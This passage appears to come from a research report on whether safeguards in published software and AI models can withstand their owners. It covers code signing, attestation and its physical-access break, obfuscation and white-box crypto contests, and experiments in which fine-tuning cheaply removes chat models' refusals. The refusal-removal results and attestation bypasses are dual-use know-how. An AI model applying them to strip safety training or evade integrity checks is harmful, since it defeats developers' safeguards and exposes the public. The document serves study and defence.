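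The proof uses the obfuscator to remove the watermark. The unmarked original, padded to the length of the marked program, computes the same function, so the obfuscated versions of the two must be indistinguishable. The obfuscated original contains no mark, except with negligible probability. If the mark survived obfuscation of the marked program even occasionally, the extraction procedure could tell the two versions apart, which would contradict the definition of iO. Obfuscation must therefore remove the mark almost every time, and the person using it needs neither the secret key nor any idea of where the mark was.

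In 2001, nobody knew how to build either iO or the watermarks it conflicts with. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build iO from four assumptions. If those assumptions hold, such watermarks cannot resist removal in general, but iO is still too slow to strip a mark from a real program.

Barak and colleagues point out that the result holds only if the marked program must behave *exactly* like the original. If small changes are allowed, a developer could alter the program's answer on one randomly chosen input and obfuscate the program to hide which input it was. Obfuscation would protect this mark because an obfuscator has to preserve every answer, including the altered one. They add that a good scheme should also stop people from making unmarked copies that behave almost like the original, which is harder, since many users would accept a copy that differs on a few inputs.

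A watermark that an image generator adds to its pictures is also part of the program's output, so an obfuscator would preserve it. But someone who wants unmarked pictures is trying to change what the program does, and the argument about exact behaviour does not rule that out.

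## Code signing, locked hardware and attestation

Obfuscation is meant to protect a program using only the program itself. In practice, companies rely on a key the user doesn't have. Either a publisher keeps the key private or a manufacturer seals it inside a chip.

### What a signature proves

Suppose the developer of the drone planner wants to sign a new release. She starts with two mathematically linked keys, a private one that she keeps and a public one that she gives to everybody. CASC's *Code Signing* (2016), a guide from an industry group, describes the steps that follow:

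1. She runs the release through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it.
2. She signs the digest with her private key. She doesn't sign the file directly because public-key algorithms are inefficient on large objects.
3. She attaches the signature to the release, along with a certificate that identifies her as the owner of the public key.
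4. Whoever receives the release computes the digest again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it.

The last step is to check whether Verify(public key, H(file), signature) accepts, where H is the hash function. Changing one byte of the file changes H(file), so the check fails.

A successful signature check confirms who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, as Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) explain in a US government white paper, but it doesn't show that the software is safe.

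A bulletin on that paper from NIST (2018), the US standards agency, distinguishes three roles: developer, signer and verifier. For safeguards, the verifier matters most. If the planner's user checks the signature on her download, it protects her from tampering by a stranger. The developer might instead have the planner check its own filter at start-up and quit if the filter has changed. But that check is part of the source code, so the user can delete it along with the filter. She can't forge the developer's signature, but she doesn't need to once the check is gone.

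In a footnote to *On GPLv3 and Modification Restrictions*, Linux developer Rusty Russell (2006) wrote that proprietary programs can contain obfuscated self-checks but that programs under the GNU General Public License (GPL) cannot, because users have the source. He suggested that verification from outside the program might address this problem.

### Secure boot

A computer starts in stages. Code built into the machine loads a small program called a boot loader, which loads the operating system, which loads everything else. Secure boot adds a signature check to these steps. In the strictest version, the manufacturer permanently stores a public key and the first piece of checking code in the chip. That code verifies the boot loader before running it. The boot loader verifies the operating system, which can verify applications. An edited program fails the check made by the stage before it. The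 user can't get around this by editing the earlier stage, because that stage would fail its own check, and the first checking code can't be rewritten.

Most personal computers use a looser version. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the machine stores certificates for checking signatures and a list of certificates and hashes that it must reject. Vendors or system owners can also allow a program that has no suitable signature by storing its hash. *NSA shares how to manage UEFI Secure Boot*, from Intelligence Community News, describes the aim as limiting start-up to programs that the machine needs and its owner trusts.

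Used this way, secure boot resembles Ana's firewall. She can approve her own edited software, but an intruder without her authority cannot. A manufacturer can use the same mathematics against the owner by keeping control of the list of approved keys. For example, a drone maker could build a flight controller that accepts only planners the company has signed. A customer could still read the planner's source and compile a version without the airport filter, but could not load it onto the drone.

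Secure boot assumes that the person holding the device can neither replace the part that contains the first key nor exploit a mistake in an early boot stage. This is a demanding assumption when that person owns the device and can work on it in private for as long as they like.

### Attestation

With attestation, a machine may run whatever its user wants, but a distant service can refuse to deal with it. Suppose every drone flight needs a clearance code from an aviation authority's server. The exchange might go like this:

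1. The server sends the user's machine a fresh random number.
2. The machine's chip computes a hash of the planner it has loaded and signs that hash together with the random number. It uses a private key that the user cannot read.
3. The server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash belongs to an approved version of the planner.
4. If both checks succeed, the server issues the code.

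The random number stops the user from resending an old report. If she removes the filter, the hash changes and she gets no clearance. The planner's source can be entirely public because the secret is in the chip.

Many current systems combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version for AI in which the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) each supply a signed report. The GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain of reports passes verification.

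A remote service learns only that a genuine key signed the report. It has to assume that the key is still inside the chip.

### A break that cost less than $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that this assumption can fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine. They extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that the attestation system rated as fully up to date. They could then also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without TEE protection. The equipment cost under $1,000 and was within reach of a hobbyist, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They also extracted signing keys from a protected environment on one of AMD's latest server processors.

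AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Intel also maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The chipmakers' decision to exclude physical attacks is more reasonable for some customers than for others. A hospital that rents a server may worry mainly about hostile software on it and may trust the cloud company to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. But someone who runs a published model on her own computer has physical access to it, so the chipmakers have excluded the adversary that the safeguard has to withstand.

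Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the relevant part of its current processors with an update, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In response, some services check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only individual processors they know to be in safe places. These measures can make attestation more trustworthy, but they do so by excluding machines that people keep at home.

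### TiVo and the third version of the GPL

The best-known dispute over locked hardware and open source involved TiVo's television recorders, which ran Linux. Linux is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, published in 1991, which requires anyone who distributes the software to supply its source. TiVo published the source, but its recorders checked signatures and ran only versions the company had signed. Owners could read and change the software but could not run the changed version on the recorder they had bought. Free-software campaigners named the practice "tivoisation".

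Russell explained the objection with a similar case, a set-top box that stops showing films its owner has paid for if she changes the software at all. She can't fix a bug, make the box work in Australia, reduce its power use or add a pause button. He had released his code so that people could make changes like these, and he believed version 2 already allowed him to stop companies from locking it down.

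The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) requires a company that distributes GPLv3 software in a consumer product to supply "Installation Information". The licence text, which *GNU General Public License (GPL3)* reprints in a product manual, defines this as the methods, procedures, authorisation keys and anything else needed to install and run a changed version. The information must be enough to ensure that nothing stops the changed software from working merely because someone has changed it.

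The duty doesn't cover products whose only significant uses are commercial or industrial, and it doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install changed software on the product. The licence also allows network operators to refuse access when a modification materially harms the network's operation, which leaves some room for attestation. A drone maker using GPLv3 code would have to let its customers load their own planners, but a network operator might still be able to keep a harmful one off its network.

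Another clause covers laws against breaking digital locks, or "technological protection measures" in legal terms. No GPLv3 program counts as part of an effective lock under those laws, and anyone who distributes such a program gives up the legal power to forbid people from getting round a lock by exercising their rights under the licence. A programmer may still release copy protection under GPLv3, but can't use these laws to stop others from removing it. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, Doganov (2006) recalled Richard Stallman, the foundation's founder, making much the same point. In Doganov's paraphrase, the licence does not forbid digital restrictions but gives people a way to escape them.

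Ten Linux kernel maintainers opposed these ideas while the licence was still a draft. In *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, Bottomley, Carvalho Chehab and colleagues (2006) called media companies' use of such locks "deeply disturbing", but they would not accept a licence that restricted what people could do with the software. They thought Linux had attracted such varied contributors partly because it imposed no such restrictions. They also argued that every attempt to draft the clauses had also covered harmless and beneficial uses of encryption, and that deciding what counts as abuse is a political judgement. They warned that a new licence would split open-source projects into incompatible camps. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had opposed the draft since it appeared in January 2006, according to Internet News' *Linux Developers Reject GPLv3* (2006).

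The maintainers wanted manufacturers to be free to build any product, including a locked one, while the foundation wanted buyers to be free to change what they bought.

Russell thought voting software was the hardest case for his own side. If people vote from home, a check that rejects altered copies could protect the election, yet some voters would have good reasons to change the software, such as making it run on a different kind of computer. He suggested four conditions for any exception:

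- The restrictions are the least that the system needs to work correctly.
- No reasonable alternative would achieve a similar result.
- The restrictions serve the interests of users as a whole.
- People have a reasonable way to show that a change does no harm, and the distributor must then allow it.

He was not convinced that an exception was worth the complications. His last condition would be especially demanding for the developer of an AI safeguard, who would have to examine other people's changes and approve those that left the safeguard working. This might mean testing many altered models.

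The Linux kernel stayed on version 2. Szmidt (2006) pointed out in the same discussion that moving it would have required written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code. A manufacturer that wants to lock a device can therefore avoid version 3's installation requirement by using Linux and leaving out GPLv3 programs, although developers who share Russell's reading of version 2 would still object.

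### Signed models

AI developers have recently begun to sign models much as programs are signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this in April 2025. A standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) followed in June, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The format lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights and settings, and one signature covers the list.

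The tool can work with Sigstore, a signing service that reduces the need to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer proves her identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a log, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed. People who download the model can check the signature themselves or trust the hosting site to do it.

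A signature reveals tampering with a model but doesn't prevent it, although Sigstore's announcement describes signed models as "tamper resistant". Anyone can still fine-tune a signed model until it stops refusing. The developer's signature won't match the altered model, but whoever altered it can publish it unsigned or sign it in their own name. A school that wants the refusals intact can avoid such copies by verifying the developer's signature.

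Signatures may be of limited use even to a user who wants the original model. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) reports that the company has signed all its Command models on the hosting site Hugging Face, and NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that signature checks still had to be enforced manually when servers download a model.

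A more basic problem is that many people don't run the files the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they use a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely, often in about four bits. Someone else usually made the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made it can sign it too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone dishonest can sign a sabotaged copy just as validly.

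An outsider could settle the matter by repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing the results bit for bit. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in one popular format, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded the full build environment that their procedure needed for an exact repetition, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which can change the resulting bytes.

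Better records could close much of this gap. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the main four-bit files from the published details alone. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. For comparison, they cite tests in which outsiders could exactly rebuild more than 96 per cent of the packages in a release of Debian, a Linux-based operating system. But an exact match shows only that a copy is faithful to its source. If someone removed the model's refusals before converting it, repeating the conversion would exactly reproduce the altered model.

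### Encrypted weights

A developer who wants to prevent changes could encrypt the weights before publishing them, so that a download is useless without a key. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions Deep-Lock, a method that might let people modify a model only with a key from an authorised user. The paper describes such methods as promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

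Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or in transit. But a processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so the customer's machine must decrypt them. If the customer can copy the decrypted weights, anyone can run the copy without the key. Nobody can recall a leaked copy or an officially released one.

The risk grows with the number of customers. Suppose 10,000 customers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Giving each customer a different key wouldn't reduce this chance, because every key would unlock the same weights.

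Attestation could help here. The developer's server would send the decryption key only to a chip that had proved it would keep the weights inside a TEE, where the customer would never see them. But the server would also send the key to a machine that had passed attestation fraudulently, as the machines in the TEE.fail study did, and one such machine could be enough to expose the weights. Restricting the model to guarded data centres would reduce this risk. Customers could then no longer run the model on their own machines, and they could inspect or retrain the weights only if the developer provided a way to do so.

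### Checks in AI chips

Some AI chips already have some of the features such controls need. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large generative models, relies on NVIDIA's H100 GPU to measure and report its own configuration, including its firmware. The proposal assumes that the GPU and the main processor work as specified, and it does not cover physical attacks, such as swapping one GPU for another. This exclusion matters in practice because Chuang and colleagues passed off a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

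A chip could in principle go further and refuse to run altered models. The simplest way would be to check the hash of the weights against a list, as secure boot does for programs. With a list of approved models, the chip would also reject a version that a law firm had fine-tuned on its own contracts, until somebody approved it. With a list of banned models, it would accept any altered copy that nobody had reported yet. The hash can show that the weights have changed, but not whether the change removed a refusal or taught the model contract law.

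Somebody would have to test the model's behaviour to judge what a change had done, and the chip would then enforce that person's decision. Any such rule would also start with chips not yet sold, so a model released with readable weights would still run on older ones.

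## Experiments on protecting conventional software from its user

If a program can't rely on a key in a chip or on a server, its own code has to protect it. Since the 1990s, designers have written programs that check themselves for changes, hidden secret keys inside running code, and scrambled programs to make them hard to understand. Other researchers have attacked these protections, usually without access to the original source code.

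### Programs that check their own code

The simplest self-check turns a program's instructions into a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if an instruction changes, and compares it with a value the developer recorded. An attacker who finds a lone check can disable it, so designers added more checks and made them harder to find.

In 1996 Aucsmith proposed an "integrity verification kernel", a part of the application that decrypts its own code as it runs and then encrypts it again. The kernel can also compute a signature over the rest of the program to detect changes. In 2001 Chang and Atallah proposed a network of guards, small pieces of code that check overlapping parts of the program. They reported only a "slight increase" in running time.

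Also in 2001, Horne and colleagues scattered "testers" through a program to check whether it had been altered. Later calculations could depend on a tester's result, so an altered program might fail long after the check that caught it, making the cause hard for the attacker to trace. A program might contain hundreds of these checks. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005) explain in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* that because the checks overlap, an attacker would have to disable almost all of them at once.

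All three designs depend on the processor executing the same code that a program reads when it checks itself. In the same paper, Wurster and colleagues showed that the person in control of a machine could violate this condition on two types of processor, including the type in most personal computers. In their test, an altered program passed its checks and ran at almost full speed, and the attacker did not need to find or understand the checks. One tool for each operating system would work against every program that relied on this kind of protection.

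van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005), in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance*, extended the result to most general-purpose processors of the time. Wurster and colleagues had tried their attack on a representative checksum rather than on the other groups' own software. That matters little, since the weakness lies in the assumption and not in the details of any one design.

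A program can escape the attack by checking the intermediate results of its calculations instead of its code, or by repeatedly moving and re-encrypting its code while it runs. Wurster and colleagues thought these methods were typically hard to add to existing programs or made them much slower. *Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (2005) proposed fixing self-checksumming by having the program change its own instructions.

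An open-source program would have a more basic problem, because a developer's tools insert these checks during compilation and a user who has the source can compile a copy without them.

### Keys hidden in running code

Encryption is normally designed to protect against an eavesdropper who sees only the scrambled message. Hiding the key is harder in a film player, because the user can watch every step as it decrypts the film. White-box cryptography is designed to hide the key even from that user. Companies have used it for copy protection and mobile payments.

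In 2002 Chow and colleagues published a white-box design for AES, a standard cipher. They fixed the key and replaced the cipher's calculations with lookup tables, which list the output for every possible input. They mixed the key into the tables and then disguised the values each table passes to the next. For example, a table might pass on 12 instead of 5, and the next table treats 12 as 5. The disguises cancel out, so the program encrypts correctly even though the key never appears in memory.

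Billet and colleagues broke this design in 2004. Their attack recovered the key in at most about 2³⁰ steps, roughly a billion, which is little work for an ordinary computer. Designers kept publishing replacements for nearly two decades, and cryptographers soon broke those too. In 2016 Bos and colleagues showed that a fully automatic attack could recover the key from most existing designs.

The WhibOx contests tested newer designs publicly. Designers submitted C programs, each containing a secret key, and *White box cryptography* notes that anyone could try to extract the keys. The first contest ran from 15 May to 24 September 2017, according to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017). Attackers broke all 94 entries, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The strongest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, lasted 28 days, and the runner-up lasted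 12.

Designers did better in 2019. Three of 27 entries were still unbroken when the contest closed, although cryptographers later broke those too. WhibOx (2019) again ranked Biryukov and Udovenko first among designers. In 2021 the organisers switched from AES to ECDSA, a method of signing messages, and none of the 97 entries survived more than two days. WhibOx (2024) set the same problem for a fourth contest.

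These attackers had source code, but in a form no programmer would choose to work with. An ordinary AES program takes a few hundred lines, while the 2019 WhibOx rules, as given in the organisers' slides, allowed up to 50 megabytes of C. Although such unwieldy code gave the designers an advantage, people competing for points broke most of the 2017 designs within a day.

A month of protection can still be worth paying for if a company replaces its film player every two weeks, but it is worth much less to the developer of a published model, who cannot withdraw the old copies.

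### People attacking obfuscated programs

Most commercial protection aims to make the program tedious to understand, a more modest goal than hiding a key. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, measured how well this works. Their five experiments involved 74 students at four universities, from undergraduates to doctoral students. Each student attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, in separate two-hour sessions.

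The students received code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled program. They first answered two questions about how the program worked, such as which lines in the racing game counted laps. Then they had to make two changes that a cheater might want. In the racing game, these were letting the car cut across the middle of the track and stopping it from using fuel. Automatic tests checked whether each change worked.

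Some students worked on plain code and others on obfuscated code. One method, identifier renaming, replaced meaningful names such as "fuel" with random ones. The other used opaque predicates, which are conditions whose result the designer knows but a reader cannot easily work out. These let the designer add branches that never run, and they roughly tripled the length of the programs.

Three experiments compared obfuscated code with plain code. Their results for the change tasks were:

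| Students | Obfuscation | Correct changes, plain code | Correct changes, obfuscated code | Mean minutes per correct change, plain and obfuscated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 and 14.8 |
| 22 doctoral | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 and 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 and 8.6 |

Renaming clearly reduced the number of successful changes and more than doubled the time the doctoral students took to make them. The more elaborate method added about three minutes and had no significant effect on success. Renaming also made participants slower to answer the comprehension questions, with the doctoral students' time rising from 4.8 minutes to 12.5, but it did not significantly change how many they got right.

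The other two experiments compared the two kinds of obfuscation directly and found no significant difference in successful changes. In one of them, undergraduates completed only 2 of 38 changes, far more because they were inexperienced than because of either kind of obfuscation.

Averages may also be the wrong measure when one successful attacker can share the result with everybody, so Ceccato and colleagues looked at the fastest success on each task. The fastest time for a doctoral student to open the shortcut was 1 minute with plain code and 10 minutes with renamed code. For the unlimited fuel, the fastest recorded time was 1 minute with plain code and 0 minutes with renamed code. A protection that doubles the average time may therefore not slow the fastest attacker on some tasks.

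Commercial products use stronger methods, such as virtualisation, which translates part of a program into instructions for an invented processor and supplies an interpreter to run them. *ShieldedCode* (2026) tested a new version with 12 graduate students, plus three professionals for validation. Participants had 30 to 45 minutes to work out each of 20 functions. They solved every unprotected function, in 12.3 minutes on average.

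Wizwand's *Manual Reverse Engineering on 20 VMP-protected functions User study*, a listing on a site that collects benchmark results, gives the rates at which people succeeded in reverse-engineering protected functions within 45 minutes. The rates were 67 and 58 per cent for two commercial products and 17 per cent for ShieldedCode. The ShieldedCode figure comes from a study by its own designers, and people with a week might do much better.

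### Language models as attackers

Since 2025, researchers have given similar work to language models. Many of the tests use agents, which are models that can call tools and act on the results for long periods without help.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) tested nine models on two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The scoring scheme listed seven things to discover about each program. Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3, scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs and worked much faster. Clearer versions of the code helped open-weight models substantially but made no significant difference to the leading closed ones, though with only five runs per condition, the test could have missed a small effect. For programs of this size, keeping the source secret may no longer hinder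 the best models much.

AI agents still fail on harder programs. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from hacking competitions, each solved by recovering a hidden string. On the hard puzzles, the agents mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what it did. Larger budgets and more reasoning turned few of these failures into successes. The results on the easier puzzles somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the models could reproduce some answers from one of the two puzzle collections without seeing the program.

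Unlike the previous two studies, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) set out to measure obfuscation. It asked models to find telltale details, such as suspicious web addresses, in disguised programs. Renaming, which had worked best against Ceccato's students, had minimal impact, as did dead code and a rearranged structure. Most models still succeeded every time against advanced structural changes. Performance collapsed completely when the details were encrypted, even though the program contained the key.

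An agent that can run the program may get past that barrier. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) points out that every obfuscator preserves what a program does, so an agent can guess how the code works and check the guess by running it. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes a trial in which agents could do this. The security company tried to hide strings in a series of increasingly hardened programs, without relying on a server or outside secret. It considered the task unwinnable in principle, because each program contained everything needed to produce its own secrets, but regarded obfuscation as "a great cost multiplier". The trial is weak evidence of how large that multiplier is, because the summary in *Articles by Rémy Salim* (2026) says the experiment failed in three ways.

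Elastic, another security company, reached a similar view. Its researchers found that models could defeat various levels of obfuscation, but heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and computation needed. They tested only defences against reading the code, not against running it.

Researchers disagree about how well obfuscation still protects software. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicts that agents will fail on the obfuscated programs that companies commonly sell. *Acoda* (2026) argues that traditional obfuscation no longer suffices and that designers need methods aimed specifically at language models. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues looked for weaknesses that such methods could exploit. They tested three agents on 24 puzzles and found that, among other weaknesses, the agents relied too readily on misleading observations and persisted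 with failing plans.

Defenders can automate their work too. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that disguises programs from AI analysis. The work required a one-time expense of $731 and about 433 hours of computing. After that, disguising each of 40 programs cost $1.94 on average, and half of them took less than 12 minutes each. Defenders may have to repeat this work for each newer model.

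Simple obfuscation now does little against strong models, but encryption and heavier methods still take an attacker time and money to defeat. Nobody has tested the same protected programs against both people and successive generations of models, so it is unknown how much these protections have weakened. The remaining obstacle is increasingly a computing bill, which an unskilled attacker can pay.

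### The quality of the evidence

The largest review of this research, *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), examined 571 papers on obfuscation and ways to defeat it, and found shortcomings in much of the work. Only 20 of the papers included experiments in which people performed tasks. Researchers broadly agreed that they should judge a protection by how much it confuses people, how well it resists tools, how easily an attacker can spot it and how much computing overhead it adds, but they had an agreed way to measure only the overhead.

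Only 7 of the 571 papers presented a new technique and tested how an opponent might respond to it. De Sutter and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because attackers look for the easiest route. A designer can truthfully report that a protection stops one tool, even if a small change to the tool would defeat the protection. The self-checking programs of 2001 had the same weakness, since their designers assumed attackers would have to find the checks.

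The review stops at the end of 2022, before most of the work on language models, and it leaves out white-box cryptography and papers only about detecting changes. WhibOx avoided some of the faults the review describes, because outsiders chose their own methods of attack and everyone could see whether they had recovered a key.

Like Falcarin and colleagues, De Sutter and colleagues expect attackers to succeed eventually, so they say defenders should aim only to make an attack cost more than it earns. This aim is more useful against commercial pirates than against a hobbyist who removes a safeguard for fun and gives the result away.

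### What the attackers did not have

Nearly all these experiments withheld the original source code from the attackers. Ceccato and colleagues did so reasoning that someone attacking a commercial program would have to reconstruct the source. An attacker who has the source can ignore it if it doesn't help, so having it cannot make the task harder. The results are therefore an upper bound on how well the same techniques could protect software whose source is public against equally skilled attackers. WhibOx is a partial exception because its entrants published source code, though only in scrambled form.

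The real figure is probably far below that bound for most of these techniques. Renaming delayed the students because it removed the names that explain a program, and an open-source developer has to publish those names.

The plain code in Ceccato's experiments comes closest to open software. It kept its names, although compiling had removed the programmers' comments. Across the three experiments that used it, students made 69 of 88 changes correctly, and the mean time for a correct change ranged from 4.5 to 11.4 minutes. The programs were a little over 1,000 lines long, and finding the right place to change in a much larger program would take longer.

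## Experiments on safeguards trained into published AI models

Developers train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests by collecting examples of such requests, pairing them with the answers a well-behaved model should give, and adjusting the model's weights until it refuses by itself. This learned refusal is spread through the same weights as the model's useful abilities, so there is no single line of code that controls it. In Ceccato's experiments, by contrast, a student could find and change the line that used up fuel in the racing game.

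Anyone who has the weights can go on training them. Training changes a model in small steps, and each step follows a rule like this one:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The loss, L, measures how far the model's answers are from those in the training examples. Its gradient, ∇L, describes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and η sets the size of the step. Using this rule doesn't require knowing what any particular weight does. The developer used it to teach the model to refuse, and a user can apply it again with different examples.

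*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer acts once, before release. The attacker then controls every update and decides when to stop. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests therefore has to publish weights on which harmful training works poorly, whichever examples the attacker picks and however long the training runs.

### What an experiment has to measure

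Researchers who test whether a model's refusals can be removed need to report how harmful the altered model is, how much general ability it keeps, and what the attacker spent.

Most recent studies measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which an AI judge rates each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores close to 0, and an answer that complies and is specific and convincing scores close to 1. Vague or muddled answers get partial scores, so the average over many requests is not the same as the share of requests that the model answers.

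Ability matters because careless training can wreck a model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, looked for the most harmful version of each model they could produce. When they ignored everything else, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model in that state may agree to help with anything, but much of its help will be wrong. So in their main results they counted an attack only if it met a condition:

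ability(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × ability(θ)

θ′ stands for the altered weights. Qwen3-8B would have to keep an accuracy of at least 53.1 per cent.

An attacker needs harmful examples and computing time, which researchers often count in training steps. Steps are a convenient but crude measure, since a step on a large model takes far more computation than one on a small model. A defence may also hold for 500 steps and fail at 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from older research on attacks against AI, which is to double the length of the attack and check that it does no better. A real attacker who can run 100 rounds can usually run 1,000.

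### Ordinary refusals

In 2023 several groups found that brief fine-tuning could undo a chat model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid them in all three sizes of Llama 2's chat model, up to 70 billion weights, with a budget of less than $200. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did the same with Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed ten harmful examples and less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken refusals.

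Training away a refusal therefore cost about as little on a closed model as on an open one, if the company sold fine-tuning. But the company has more ways to respond. Hossain and colleagues divide defences into those that strengthen the model before release, those that change how the customer's fine-tuning runs, and those that repair the model afterwards. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use all three kinds, while the publisher of an open-weight model can use only the first. A company can also screen its customers' training examples, though Hossain and colleagues cite research in which disguised examples got past such screening.

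The 2023 work left open what an attacker gains. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured models' knowledge separately from their tendency to answer. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

To measure willingness, the researchers put together questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks and counted how often each model complied. To measure knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its nearly 4,000 questions cover expertise that a weapon-maker would need, but the questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. If a model did refuse, the researchers could still see which answer it had assigned the highest probability.

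Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous biology requests. After Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy on the biology test hardly changed, ranging from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to 85 per cent for the largest with or without the refusals. Meta's safety training had taught the models to refuse the requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

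Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two measures to estimate how dangerous a model is in practice:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

A model that gets 85 per cent of the biology questions right scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and about 0.81 if it complies with 95 per cent. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap". The gap grew with model size in both families because the larger models answered more questions correctly. A developer who tests only the original model misses this increase, since most of the intact Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

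The multiplication assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test, so the score is too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to reflect damage to the model. One method of removing refusals typically made answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Another method made almost no difference to the answers.

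### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Earlier studies used different models, attacks and scoring methods, so nobody could say which model or defence was strongest. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test all the models and defences in the same way, and presented it at a conference in August 2026.

The main experiment covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training as assistants. Others were chat models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

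Of the nine kinds of tampering, two were fine-tuning on harmless data, as a law firm might do with its contracts, and six were fine-tuning on harmful data. The ninth altered the signals inside the model while it ran, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that met the condition on ability. These 7,560 trials gave the attacker a fair chance to find an approach that suited each model.

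All 21 models failed, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference. One kind of harmful fine-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84 across all of them, while the two simplest kinds averaged 0.82 and 0.81. An attacker who knew only the basics would therefore have done nearly as well as one who had read the latest research.

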